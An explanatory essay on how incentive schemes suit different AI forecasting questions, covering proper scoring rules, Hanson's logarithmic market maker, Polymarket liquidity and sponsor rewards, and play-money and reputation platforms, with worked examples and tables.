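# Matching forecasting incentives to different kinds of AI questions

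## Three kinds of AI question and what an incentive has to do

People who plan around artificial intelligence want forecasts of when a laboratory will release its next model, how soon a machine will be able to do some job, and how likely a disaster is. Anyone who asks for such forecasts has to choose an incentive scheme, the rule that decides what a forecaster gains or loses from a forecast. Such schemes are older than the current interest in AI. The University of Iowa ran a small market on the 1988 US presidential election. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) describes how Hewlett-Packard and Siemens later set up internal markets to forecast printer sales and a software deadline.

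With elections and printer sales, everyone learns the answer fairly soon, and the forecasters who were right are still around to collect their winnings. Only some questions about AI meet both conditions.

### The questions

A near-term question is about an event such as a release or a benchmark score, and it resolves within about a year. Resolution is the official decision, under rules written in advance, on how a question came out. A multi-year capability question is about when AI will reach some ability, and nobody expects the answer for several years. A catastrophe question is unresolvable if a "yes" outcome would leave nobody able to pay or collect a reward, or if nobody could ever observe the answer.

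| | Near-term question | Multi-year capability question | Unresolvable catastrophe question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Will OpenAI release GPT-6 by December 31, 2026? | In which year will an AI system first do a software engineer's job unaided? | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? |
| Time to resolution | Weeks to a year | Several years, perhaps decades | 2100 for "no", never for "yes" |
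| Clarity of resolution | High, with disputes at the edges | Depends on the test that stands in for the ability | No survivor could record a "yes" |
| Who holds private information | Laboratory staff and their partners | Laboratory staff, but only about current projects | Nobody knows the answer |
| Can a winner collect? | Yes, within months | Yes, after years with money locked up | Only if the answer is "no" |

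Even the easy questions need some careful drafting. Struct, a site that lists prediction-market contracts, reproduces the rules of the GPT-6 contract. An open beta or an open rolling waitlist counts as a release, but a closed beta does not. A product called GPT-5.5 does not count, but one with another name does if people recognise it as the successor to GPT-5. The contract is resolved using OpenAI's own announcements, with credible press reports as a check. People could still disagree about whether a product is recognised as the successor, and disputes arise even over more clear-cut questions. In 1994, the Iowa market offered contracts on how many US Senate seats each party would win. The day after the election, with some votes still uncounted, Senator Richard Shelby switched parties, which raised the question of which party his seat should count towards.

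Questions about capabilities are harder to draft, because "do a software engineer's job" is not an event with a date. Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that traders in 2003 could not bet on whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, only on whether someone would have found them by a certain day. Capability questions must likewise be turned into events that can be checked by a set date. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) turned "AI is strong at software engineering" into a score above 70% by 2030 on APPS, a collection of programming problems. That version will have a clear answer, but it is a different question, since a system could solve most of the exercises and still be very bad at maintaining a company's code.

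Private information matters because an incentive can only draw out what somebody knows or could find out. Some people certainly know about model releases in advance. In February 2026, OpenAI dismissed an employee who had used confidential information to trade on prediction markets, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), which relays WIRED's reporting. The analytics firm Unusual Whales also flagged 77 suspicious positions across 60 wallet addresses on OpenAI-related events, though this does not prove that insiders held them.

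Economists used to expect such insiders to deter trading, because nobody wants to bet against someone who already knows the answer. Wolfers and Zitzewitz cite contracts on the next Supreme Court retirement and on the future of the papacy, which attracted very little trade. AI companies look like an exception. The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026) reports that a contract on when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would list its shares had drawn $6 million in trading by October 28, 2026. The company's own bankers surely knew more about the date than the public did. The volume shows that people will trade against insiders, but not that the resulting prices are accurate.

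On a question that takes years to resolve, an insider's advantage probably shrinks to knowing which models are being trained now. On whether humans will be extinct by 2100, even the person best placed to know can offer only arguments.

### Three tasks

*Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) lists three jobs that a prediction market does, and the list applies to any incentive scheme. The scheme has to get people to report their beliefs honestly, get them to do research so that those beliefs are well informed, and combine many opinions into one number.

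Getting honest forecasts is a problem even among colleagues. Siemens staff trading in the internal market predicted that the firm would definitely miss its software deadline, even though the official planning tools indicated at the time that it could be met. Staff might have had reasons to express that view in a trade but not in a meeting, and an AI laboratory's employees and critics have similar reasons to be less than honest in public.

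A scheme can do one of these jobs and neglect the others. A flat fee gives an expert no reason to lie, but also no reason to research the question. Paying for accuracy encourages both honesty and effort, but the organiser still has to decide how to average the experts' probabilities. A market price averages opinions in proportion to the money behind them, which is a good weighting only if the people with the money are well informed.

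Incentives don't create information. Wolfers and Zitzewitz expect prediction markets to do badly when there is little useful information to aggregate. Their example is Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, where the public evidence was poor and traders were as misled as everyone else.

### Reading a price as a probability

The standard prediction-market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose the GPT-6 contract trades at 60 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 70% values the contract at 70 cents, so buying it at 60 cents has an expected profit of 10 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 50% expects to make the same 10 cents by selling. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down. Observers read the price it settles at as a probability, so they take 60 cents to mean a 60% chance.

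The price of a contract on a model release by a deadline rises on rumours and falls as the deadline approaches without news. A 2003 contract on a resignation moved the same way. The betting exchange TradeSports offered a contract that paid $100 if Admiral John Poindexter left his post at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, by the end of August. Early trading put it around $40. On July 31 reporters cited insiders who expected him to go, and within minutes the price was near $80. No date followed, and the price slid back toward $50 in August. On August 12 Poindexter wrote that he would leave on the 29th, and the contract closed that day at $96.

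A question about which year an AI ability will arrive needs several contracts, each with a different deadline. If "by the end of 2030" trades at 35 cents and "by the end of 2032" at 50, the prices imply a 15% chance that the ability arrives in 2031 or 2032, and a median date at the end of 2032. With enough deadlines, a reader can recover nearly the whole distribution.

For ordinary events, market prices work fairly well as probabilities. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues recorded TradeSports prices before 208 American football games and found that the favourites had an average price of 65.1 and won 65.9% of the time. But treating a price as a probability assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the expected number of dollars. Wolfers and Zitzewitz think this assumption is fair when the stakes are small, except for events that change how much a dollar is worth to the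 trader. Transformative AI could well be such an event, and extinction is the extreme case, since the payout would be worthless.

Markets also usually overprice unlikely events. In July 2003, with the S&P 500 share index at 985, traders on TradeSports were bidding $5 and asking $8 for a contract that paid $100 if the index ended the year under 600. Option prices on the much larger Chicago exchange implied that the contract was worth about $1. So a $5 price for a contract that pays $100 if a remote AI disaster happens would be weak evidence that any sensible person thinks the chance is 5%.

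### Scoring a stated probability

A forecaster can also skip the trading and simply state a probability, which the organiser scores once the question resolves. The organiser then needs a proper scoring rule: a formula that gives forecasters the best expected score for reporting the probability they believe. Karger and colleagues give the two usual ones, where *f* is the probability that the forecaster assigned to the outcome that actually occurred:

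Brier score = 2 × (1 − *f*)²

Logarithmic score = ln(*f*)

The Brier score runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2. The logarithmic score is also 0 at best, but it can fall without limit.

Take a forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance and reports some number *r*. If the event happens, the Brier score is 2(1 − *r*)²; if it does not, the score is 2*r*². Weighting the two cases by the forecaster's own belief gives the expected score:

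0.7 × 2(1 − *r*)² + 0.3 × 2*r*² = 0.42 + 2(*r* − 0.7)²

The squared term on the right is zero when *r* is 0.7 and positive otherwise. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster does best by reporting 70%. Reporting any other probability raises the expected score by twice the square of the difference between the report and the forecaster's actual belief.

This is less automatic than it looks. The obvious alternative is to charge forecasters the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome, and that rule rewards exaggeration:

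| Report, for a belief of 70% | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected logarithmic score (closer to 0 is better) | Expected plain distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.42 | −0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.50 | −0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.60 | minus infinity | 0.30 |

Under plain distance, someone who believes 70% should claim to be certain.

A proper rule rewards research too. If a day's reading would move the same forecaster to either 95% or 45%, with equal odds, it would lower the expected Brier score from 0.42 to about 0.30. Whether that improvement is worth a day depends on what the organiser pays per point.

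The two rules differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 1.96 and 2.00, while their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who gave the event 0% would get the worst possible Brier score but could recover over later questions, whereas their logarithmic score would be minus infinity, however well they did afterward. Karger and colleagues prefer the logarithmic rule for existential risks because disputes there are often between a small probability and a much smaller one.

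### Four designs

People build the usual designs from contracts and scores. In a real-money market, such as Polymarket or Kalshi, traders win cash from one another on contracts like the one above. In a play-money market, such as Manifold, they trade in a platform currency that they cannot redeem for cash. Collins notes in *Prediction markets* that Manifold users can create a market on any topic. With reputation scoring, forecasters earn a public accuracy record instead of a trading profit. In a paid expert panel, recruited members answer a set list of questions for a fee, with or without a bonus for accuracy.

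### Rigour against relevance

Every design requires someone to pick the questions, and the easiest ones to score tend not to be the ones people need answered. Karger and colleagues call this the trade-off between rigour and relevance. Few ministers would change a policy based on whether GPT-6 comes out before or after New Year's Eve, although that question has a clear answer. Knowing whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century would change many policies, but no organiser can score those forecasts in time to be useful.

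One way to ease the trade-off is to look for short-run questions whose answers ought to move opinion on the long-run ones. Karger and colleagues arrange such questions in a tree. Theirs starts with AI's score on the APPS programming test in 2030, goes on to whether growth is explosive by 2045, meaning that world output is growing by more than 15% a year, and ends with whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. The numbers are made up for illustration. The chance of explosive growth is 45% if AI passes the programming test and 10% if it fails. The chance of catastrophe ranges from 1% to 20% across the final branches. A second tree starts with whether the Boston Red Sox win the 2030 World Series. The chance of explosive growth is 15% either way, so the baseball question is uninformative about AI even though it is perfectly rigorous.

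They turn the contrast into a measure called the evidence ratio, which is the gap between forecasters' average long-run estimates on the two branches divided by how much the forecasters disagree within each branch. A high ratio marks a short-run question worth asking. But the ratio measures what forecasters *think* would change their minds, and they may be wrong about which early signs matter. Karger and colleagues concede that no one yet knows how fast the link between early indicators and distant outcomes fades. They advise keeping a portfolio that combines questions that resolve cleanly but may not matter much with important questions that may never resolve.

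The questions closest to an actual decision are the hardest to score. A government considering a licence for large AI training runs wants to know how much the licence would lower the risk. Karger and colleagues would have forecasters estimate the chance of catastrophe with and without the policy, then subtract. Only one of those worlds will exist, so even a forecaster alive in 2100 will not find out whether the difference was right.

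## The case for real-money markets, with subsidies where traders are few

A commentator who predicts that AI will take over bookkeeping by 2028 loses little if it doesn't, and may gain an audience in the meantime. A trader who buys shares in the same prediction at 60 cents each loses the full 60 cents per share if it is wrong. Hanson (2003) argues in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that this gives traders a reason to be honest, since acting on a belief they do not hold means making a bet they expect to lose.

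Profit also pays for research. Suppose a trader spends a week on hiring notices and chip deliveries and concludes that a release contract priced at 60 cents is worth 80. Buying 5,000 shares at that price has an expected profit of $1,000. Nobody had to commission the work or know in advance who would be good at it. Traders pick the questions they think they understand best, and those who overrate their expertise lose money. More confident traders stake more, so their opinions move the price further. Hanson adds that the organiser doesn't need to correct for common biases, because anyone who spots one can make money by trading against it.

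His evidence comes from outside AI. The Iowa election market was more accurate than the major polls in 451 of 596 comparisons. Hewlett-Packard's internal markets beat the official printer forecasts six times out of eight, although the official forecasters could see the market prices. Orange-juice futures improve on the US government's weather forecasts. Eight printer forecasts is a small sample, and all of these questions were resolved quickly and had a steady supply of news. Still, these results are decent evidence that real-money markets can beat the obvious alternative when people trade in them.

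Ezra Brodey, who used to run markets at the betting site Insight Prediction, applied the argument to AI in a 2023 funding pitch on Manifund, a site where donors back small projects. He wrote that an OpenAI employee with secret knowledge of the company's progress is unlikely to join a site without cash rewards just to correct its forecasts, but might join Polymarket to make a quick $8,000. Such a trade may not be legal. Brodey also expected real money to drive out bad forecasters, who can continue indefinitely if they lose only points. Real money also gives good forecasters a living, or at least a side income. Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record, had made close to $19,000 on Insight Prediction.

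### Why the traders don't come

Few people trade on the future of AI, which is odd if the arguments above are right. This is partly because people worry about insiders, since betting is zero-sum and whatever insiders win, others lose. Hanson draws on Milgrom and Stokey's 1982 theorem that rational people who have already insured themselves against their risks, and who care only about what their winnings will buy, should not bet against each other, even when some have private information.

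The theorem doesn't apply to real markets because some people trade for other reasons. Sports fans enjoy it, and many people overrate their own judgement. Others are hedging, which means accepting a slightly bad price in exchange for protection, as homeowners do with fire insurance. An illustrator could in principle hedge against AI by buying contracts that pay out if employment in illustration collapses. If many illustrators did so, their premiums would fund the traders who study the question. But according to the 2026 essay *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, firms have not yet created enough demand for hedging AI's effects on jobs.

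Without hedgers and enthusiasts, trading is worse than zero-sum because, as Brodey notes, traders also face transaction costs, risk and opportunity cost. The opportunity cost, which is what the money tied up in a position could have earned elsewhere, grows with the time to resolution.

Hanson describes an extreme case in which one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they know nothing about it. Nobody will trade with that person, so the information never reaches the price. Questions about unreleased AI systems can be much like this.

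Thin markets also tend to stay thin. The trader who expected to make $1,000 on 5,000 shares would make only $10 if there were 50 shares on offer, and would spend the week on something else. This market lacks liquidity, which is how much people can trade without moving the price far. Advocates therefore propose a subsidy, which is money that a sponsor puts into a market so that informed traders have something to win.

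### Hanson's market maker

With a lone expert, the organiser can pay according to a scoring rule, and nobody needs to take the other side of a bet. A problem arises when a second expert gives a different number and also wants to be paid. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, solves this by having everyone take turns using one shared scoring rule.

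The sponsor posts a starting forecast, which anyone can replace at any time. Whoever does so receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. With the logarithmic rule and a scale factor *b*, in dollars, that comes to:

payment = *b* × ln(new probability ÷ old probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurs. The payment can be negative, so the forecaster must leave a deposit to cover the worst case. Forecasters cannot change the old forecast, so their best plan is to report what they believe, just as under an ordinary proper scoring rule. If one person moves the forecast from 50% to 65%, another moves it to 80%, and the event happens, their payments sum to *b* × ln(80 ÷ 50). The sponsor would owe the same total however many people had made the move from 50% to 80%.

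The same rule can run as a trading program, known as an automated market maker, which always stands ready to sell shares that pay $1 if a given outcome occurs. The program keeps a tally of the shares it has sold on each of *n* outcomes, *q*₁ to *qₙ*, and puts them into a cost function:

*C* = *b* × ln(e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*) + … + e^(*qₙ*/*b*))

A buyer pays the difference between *C* after the purchase and *C* before it. The current price of outcome *i* is e^(*qᵢ*/*b*) divided by the sum in the brackets, so the prices always add up to $1.

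*Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) gives *b* × ln *n* as the upper limit on the sponsor's loss in a market that opens with no shares sold. At the start, each of the *n* terms in the sum equals 1, so *C* is *b* × ln *n*. By the end, traders have paid in the final *C* minus that amount. If outcome *i* occurs, the program owes *qᵢ* dollars. The final *C* is at least *qᵢ*, because e^(*qᵢ*/*b*) is one of the terms in its sum. So the loss cannot exceed *b* × ln *n*, however well informed the traders are.

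Take a yes/no question with *b* set at $1,000. Both prices open at 50 cents, and the sponsor can lose at most 1,000 × ln 2, or $693. A trader who believes the chance is 80% buys "yes" shares until they cost 80 cents. That takes 1,386 shares and $916, an average of 66 cents each, because the price climbs as she buys. If the event happens, she collects $1,386 and makes a profit of $470. Otherwise she loses the $916. If 80% really is the right probability, her expected profit is:

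0.8 × $470 − 0.2 × $916 = $193

The sponsor's expected loss is the same $193. It approaches $693 only if traders push the price almost all the way to the correct answer.

A reward of $193 does not buy much research. To offer $2,000 for the same correction, the sponsor has to multiply *b* by more than ten, and the other sums grow in proportion:

| *b* | Most the sponsor can lose | Trader's outlay to move the price from 50% to 80% | Trader's expected profit if 80% is right |
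|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $69 | $92 | $19 |
| $1,000 | $693 | $916 | $193 |
| $10,400 | $7,200 | $9,500 | $2,000 |

So a sponsor must risk about $7,200 to offer that $2,000, and only a trader with $9,500 to spare can earn all of it. The sponsor can't avoid this kind of risk by changing the market maker's formula. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) proves that, for a wide class of market makers, any given minimum of liquidity comes with a minimum worst-case loss. Some formulas offer more liquidity near even odds and others near the extremes, but none can offer more at every price for the same maximum loss.

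The reward is also very uneven. With *b* at $1,000 and a true probability of 80%, moving the price from 50% to 65% earns an expected $139, and moving it from there to 80% earns $54. Correcting a price of 75% to 80% earns only $7, yet that correction may well take a week of reading, while the move from 50% to 65% may need only common sense. A critic of Brodey's proposal suspected this imbalance, and Brodey largely agreed, though he thought the biggest winners would be traders who caught large swings later. That seems right for questions with regular news, but when little happens for years, the subsidy mostly goes to whoever trades first.

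Unlikely events are also expensive for the sponsor. *LOPMM* (2026) gives the loss for any opening price as *b* × ln(closing price ÷ opening price), where both prices are for the outcome that occurs. With *b* still at $1,000, a sponsor who opens a contract at 10% could lose $2,303 if the event happens. A trader who correctly raises the estimate from 10% to 20% expects to earn only $44.

The rule is especially attractive for AI because, as Hanson shows, a sponsor who has paid for a set of basic questions can let people bet on every combination of them at no extra subsidy, provided *b* stays the same. A bet on explosive growth *given that* AI passes some programming test would leave the estimated chance of passing the test unchanged. Traders could therefore fill in a tree of linked questions, each working on the branch they understand. However, updating the prices can become computationally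 intractable when there are many linked questions.

Hanson's technology market did not test the argument about money at risk. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) describes two projects that used such rules with funding from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. DAGGRE ran from 2011 to 2013 with about 100 questions at a time on foreign events, and its payments to users did not depend on their performance. Its successor, SciCast, was planned to have about 1,000 questions on science and technology and to pay users nothing.

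### Paying people to leave offers open

Polymarket now runs an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and to sell. If the best offer to buy is at 49 cents and the best offer to sell is at 51, the gap of 2 cents is the spread. Anyone who leaves an offer in the book can lose money when news breaks. If a laboratory announces its new model overnight, the first trader to see the news will buy a contract now worth 95 cents for 51, and whoever left the offer bears the loss. The spread earned from ordinary customers covers such losses on a busy contract but not on a quiet one, so people withdraw their offers there.

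Liquidity rewards pay them to stay. The formula is in Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards*, part of its technical documentation. Each contract has a maximum distance from the midpoint, *v*, beyond which an offer earns nothing. An ordinary offer at distance *s* gets this weight for each share:

weight = ((*v* − *s*) ÷ *v*)²

With *v* at 3 cents, an offer 1 cent from the midpoint counts for 44% of its size, and an offer 2 cents away counts for 11%. Once a minute, at a random moment, the system adds up each trader's weighted offers on each side of the book and credits the smaller total. One-sided offers get a third of the credit, or none if the midpoint is below 10 cents or above 90. Traders then split the day's pot in proportion to their credits. A trader with 111 points on one side and 175 on the other would get credit for 111, and would earn $3.33 from a $30 pot if everyone else's credits came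 to 889 all day.

The formula's payments don't depend on how the question resolves. A market maker who copies the current midpoint all year earns as much as one who has studied the subject and makes the same offers. The informed trader benefits only indirectly, by being able to buy 5,000 shares where only 50 used to be available. Hanson's rule instead pays people for moving the price towards the truth.

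In February 2026 Polymarket began to let anyone add money to a market's rewards. TradeInformer's *What are Sponsor Rewards on Polymarket and how do they work?* gives the example of a sponsor who deposits $1,000 with a limit of $100 a day, so the money lasts ten days. The sponsor gets no money back. TradeInformer suggests that the most obvious sponsor is a trader with a large holding in an illiquid market. *Polymarket Traders Vote on Jesus' Return* (Capozzalo and Squiffs, 2026) describes how this could work. A trader buys at 50 cents in an empty market, believing the contract is worth 75, and then pays for rewards that attract enough buyers to sell to. If the trader is right about the contract's value, this may also make the price more accurate.

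### Who would pay for markets on AI?

*Subsidize Real Money Prediction Markets on High Impact Topics* describes Brodey's small-scale attempt at such a subsidy. He raised $8,000 for a trading program that would keep offers open on Polymarket contracts about geopolitics and AI. Because Americans could not legally trade there, a collaborator in Spain had to deploy the money. Polymarket also asked Brodey to stick to questions that would resolve by the end of the year, which ruled out most of the questions people have about AI capabilities.

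The program put about $6,000 into six contracts, only one of which concerned AI (the number of parameters in GPT-4). When Brodey drew up the accounts, the program was down about $4,400, two-thirds of it on a single contract about whether Ukraine would cut the land route to Crimea. The loss isn't a failure in itself, because the traders on the other side earned that money. Brodey estimated the extra trading at about $76,000 but did not measure whether the prices became more accurate.

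A Polymarket trader made a larger proposal, entirely about AI. Before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the trader noticed that the contract on whether an AI would win a gold medal there carried rewards of $5 a day and had very few offers. The trader asked donors to fund ten AI contracts at $30 a day each for six months, about $55,000 in total. The trader argued that the most successful traders ignore illiquid contracts, and would start researching AI if they could make serious money from it. Rewards should also attract more offers per dollar on AI than on other subjects, because the odds of something happening within a year rarely jump from one hour to the next, so offers left open are less likely to be accepted at outdated prices. The trader acknowledged standing to gain from the scheme, and expected it to increase trading but was less sure it would improve accuracy. It is unclear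 whether anyone funded it.

Six months of rewards at $30 a day would use up about $5,500 per contract, whether or not anyone learned anything. Under Hanson's rule, the same $5,500 could instead be the maximum loss on a yes/no contract. That would support a *b* of about $7,900 and an expected profit of about $1,500 for a trader who correctly moved the price from 50% to 80%. If the price never moved, the sponsor would get the money back.

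The 2026 essay is more ambitious, calling on AI laboratories, large technology companies and philanthropic donors to sponsor two kinds of contracts. One would cover employment and wages in particular occupations after one, two and five years, using the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual figures for about 830 occupations. The other would cover AI capabilities, such as scores on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 or the "coffee test", in which a machine must walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. With both kinds of contracts, readers could see whether traders expected rapid progress in AI but little change in employment, which would mean they expected firms to adopt the technology slowly.

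*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* also sets four tests for a contract. People must be able to check the answer, which rules out asking whether AI *caused* a change in sales. The data must be published in the same form for the life of the contract, which rules out figures a single company discloses voluntarily. The outcome must be too big for a trader to manipulate. And enough people must care about the question to trade it.

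AI questions that do well on one of these tests often do badly on another. The contract on GPT-6's release date attracts attention, but OpenAI alone decides when to release the model, so the contract does badly on manipulation. Occupational employment does well on everything except attention, the one thing a sponsor might be able to buy. Benchmark scores are easy to check, but organisers revise or retire benchmarks, which is a serious problem for a five-year contract. The coffee test would stay the same, but somebody would have to run it.

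The essay admits that nobody knows how much sponsorship is enough, and asks a large player either to take part or to fund research. One possible funder is Polymarket's new institute, whose launch Grigera Naón (2026) reported in July in *Polymarket launches institute to fund independent academic research on prediction markets*. A useful experiment would randomly choose which of a large set of AI contracts receive rewards, then compare their accuracy with that of the rest.

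Tournaments can also pay forecasters for accuracy, without any trading. An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus replied to the essay that the site's tournament on the same labour questions has a $35,000 prize pool, $30,000 of which rewards accuracy.

### What $70,000 bought in the Jesus market

The largest sponsorship so far came in February 2026, shortly after Polymarket opened the feature. A user called SixCart put about $70,000 into rewards for a popular contract on whether Jesus Christ would return before 2027, apparently by mistake, according to Capozzalo and Squiffs. The rewards were due to be paid out at $35,634 a day for two days. Some traders complained that they received less than they were owed, and Polymarket soon added a way to cancel a sponsorship, so traders may not have received the full amount.

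The effect on the order book was enormous. Telonex's *How Sponsored Liquidity Rewards Rewired Polymarket's Jesus Market* compares the week before with the three days after. Telonex sells prediction-market data, so it has some interest in an exciting result, but the changes are too large to argue with:

| | Before the rewards | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shares on offer at the best price | 1× | 23.5× |
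| Cost of pushing the price up by one cent | 1× | 7.8× |
| Share of the time when someone could buy $100,000 of "yes" | 4.3% | 100% |
| Traders whose offers other people accepted, in a day | 302 | 639 |
| Typical spread | 0.1 cents | 0.1 cents |

The spread did not change because it was already as small as the platform allows.

None of this is evidence of better information. As Telonex points out, no polls or court rulings come out that would help traders judge whether the Second Coming is due this year. "Yes" shares cost 3 to 4 cents, and Telonex has no test of whether the rewards made that price more accurate. It is hard to imagine one. The episode does show that the rewards work just as well on a question with nothing to find out. Had a sponsor put the same $70,000 at risk under Hanson's rule, with an opening price of 3.5 cents, the most it could lose if Jesus did not return would be about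 $750, because traders would have had almost nothing to correct.

Telonex also compared the profits of new and older wallets. Of the 987 new wallets that appeared the day after the rewards, 57% were in profit, with a median gain of $7.52. Among older wallets, 66% were in profit, with a median gain of $30.10. Telonex takes this as a sign that sponsorship attracts less sophisticated traders. This is weak evidence, because the older wallets had more time to make money and hundreds of new wallets were already appearing daily before the sponsorship began. Less sophisticated traders are also not necessarily bad for a market, since the chance to profit from their losses attracts informed traders, as long as there is relevant information to be had.

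Even the effect on trading volume is uncertain. Capozzalo and Squiffs report more than $29 million in 24 hours, while Telonex counts $11.5 million over the contract's main three months. These sources must be counting differently, and Telonex includes only the dollars that buyers and sellers paid when they accepted an offer.

The sponsorship's most useful effect was probably protection from manipulation. Earlier that month, one wallet had made 98.8% of a day's "yes" purchases and briefly pushed the price up. Doing the same after the sponsorship would have cost far more. That protection matters to anyone who wants to cite a market price on AI risk to legislators. But a deep order book also makes honest corrections harder. If the midpoint is wrong, someone with good information and $500 will barely move it, and the price will stay wrong until a richer trader notices.

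### If the sponsors all think alike

A reader of the 2026 essay, writing as a trader, objected that a few big sponsors with similar views could produce what looks like a confident price from a deep market without adding any new information.

The essay's distinction between paying for a market and setting its price is a partial answer. A laboratory that sponsors rewards on Polymarket pays people to post offers near the midpoint, but traders determine where that midpoint is. Under Hanson's rule the sponsor does choose the opening price, but anyone who disagrees can expect to profit by changing it. If Anthropic opened a contract at 70% with *b* set at $1,000, and the true chance was 30%, sceptics who moved the price to 30% could expect to make about $340 at Anthropic's expense.

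The answer is weaker if sponsors seed a market by making the offers themselves, which the essay also describes. Their offers then reflect their own beliefs, and traders have to outspend them to move the price. Sponsors also choose the questions. Laboratories might fund contracts on benchmark scores but never one on whether their own model will cause a serious accident. Donors who share a view of AI could leave out different questions. A mix of sponsors would help, as would letting outsiders propose contracts.

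A narrow spread is also a poor sign of agreement. The Jesus market's spread was as tight as it could be when four wallets held 72% of the net "yes" position. Market makers who earn rewards for staying close to the midpoint don't need their own view of the question, so hundreds of them can quote around a price that reflects the research of very few people.

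## The case for play money and reputation scoring

Most questions about AI will never find a sponsor willing to put thousands of dollars behind them. One example is Manifold's *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"*, which asks whether either government will put at least $10 billion into a single AI project and seems to have attracted seven traders. It still gives a probability for each deadline: 8% by 2026, 42% by 2027, 59% by 2028, 70% by 2029 and 77% by 2030. Seven people trading for fun could be badly wrong, but their estimates are a starting point, and anyone who thinks 42% is too high can push it down without spending real money.

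To open such a question, an author spends a little play currency and writes the rules. Another Manifold page lists dozens of possible AI events in 2026. One is whether the research group Epoch AI will estimate that somebody has used more than 5 × 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train a model. Another is whether at least three people will go on hunger strike against AI. A trader asked whether three people in separate strikes would count, and was told in the comments that they must all be in the same one. This process is much quicker than drafting a contract for a regulated exchange, but traders depend on one volunteer's reading of the rules.

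Organisers who avoid real money also avoid most of the law on gambling and derivatives. They don't have to look after customers' deposits, and employers can use play money with staff whom they couldn't reasonably require to bet their own. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (2022) described real-money markets in the United States as facing "near-impossible regulatory hurdles". Kalshi and Polymarket have since grown enormously, so the legal advantage has shrunk, but it probably still matters for AI questions about serious harm. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that US regulators tolerate bets on sport but dislike bets on wars, and they could easily object to a contract on deaths from an AI accident for the same reason.

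### How many questions, and how many forecasters

The large platforms don't seem to publish separate counts of their AI questions, so any comparison has to use the nearest available figures. Polymarket's Technology category covers AI, large technology companies and science. For Metaculus, which relies on reputation scoring, the best figures come from its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a set of questions about AI and jobs. Accrue's *Manifold Creator* lists individual Manifold users' questions with the number of traders on each. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* counts contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket about risks such as wars, epidemics and bank failures.

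| Platform | Questions | Activity on one question |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold | No AI total; any user can add one | 9 to 136 traders, in a sample of ten AI questions |
| Metaculus | 93 on AI and jobs; over 11,000 resolved on all subjects | 23 to 56 active forecasters on each jobs question |
| Polymarket | 499 in Technology, August 2026 | Median of $82,000 traded on contracts about risks, with Kalshi's included |
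| Kalshi | No AI total | As above |

The Manifold range probably overstates how many traders a typical question attracts, because Accrue lists each user's most heavily traded questions first. Narrow questions certainly attract fewer, with Accrue showing 15 traders on whether anyone would get round the safeguards of GPT-OSS-120b, a downloadable OpenAI model, and nine on the release date of a rumoured Anthropic product called KAIROS.

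Dollar volume is also hard to compare with the number of participants, since $82,000 could come from a thousand small bets or two large ones. But real-money exchanges have an obvious reason to list what people want to bet on. Sport makes up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, according to Astral Codex Ten. Play-money and reputation sites can host a question even if it interests only nine people.

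### What a limited balance does

Play money is useful only if traders have a limited amount of it. New Manifold users get 1,000 units of mana, the site's currency, and mana they put into one question is not available for others. A trader with a hunch about KAIROS therefore has to decide whether it is better than her other hunches.

Accurate traders also gain influence. Suppose two people start with 1,000 mana and each bets a tenth of their current balance on 50 contracts, all priced at 50. One is right 30 times and the other 20 times. The first finishes with about 2,120 mana and the second with about 285, so the first can stake more than seven times as much on each question. On NewsFutures, an exchange that opened in the early 2000s, the most successful traders accumulated as much as 20,000 times the initial allowance.

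Servan-Schreiber and colleagues thought play money might have an advantage because the wealth behind real-money prices may come from an inheritance or a talent for something other than forecasting, while traders in a play-money market can only become rich by being right. A reader of Astral Codex Ten added that successful traders can use their influence on the subjects they know best.

Rosenbloom and Notz (2005) came to the opposite conclusion because, like Brodey, they thought play money lets bad forecasters carry on. NewsFutures did let them carry on, by topping up anyone whose balance fell too low. Hypermind, a play-money exchange that mostly covers politics, gives no refills, so its bad forecasters go broke.

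In *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets*, Gruca, Berg and Cipriano tested whether a play-money exchange becomes more accurate as its successful traders get richer. They compared the first-weekend takings of 568 films released between 1999 and 2002 with forecasts from the Hollywood Stock Exchange, where players trade shares in films. The average error was 37% in 1999, 30% in 2000, 33% in 2001 and 36% in 2002, so there was no lasting improvement. The researchers suspect that newcomers cancelled out the gains. The exchange grew from 350,000 registered traders in 1999 to more than a million by May 2003, all of whom received the usual starting balance. If so, a growing site can't rely on its experienced traders to keep prices accurate.

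In 2022, people could buy Manifold's currency, mana, with dollars. The site ranked traders by profit instead of balance, so nobody could buy a good record, but buyers could still use the extra mana to move market prices.

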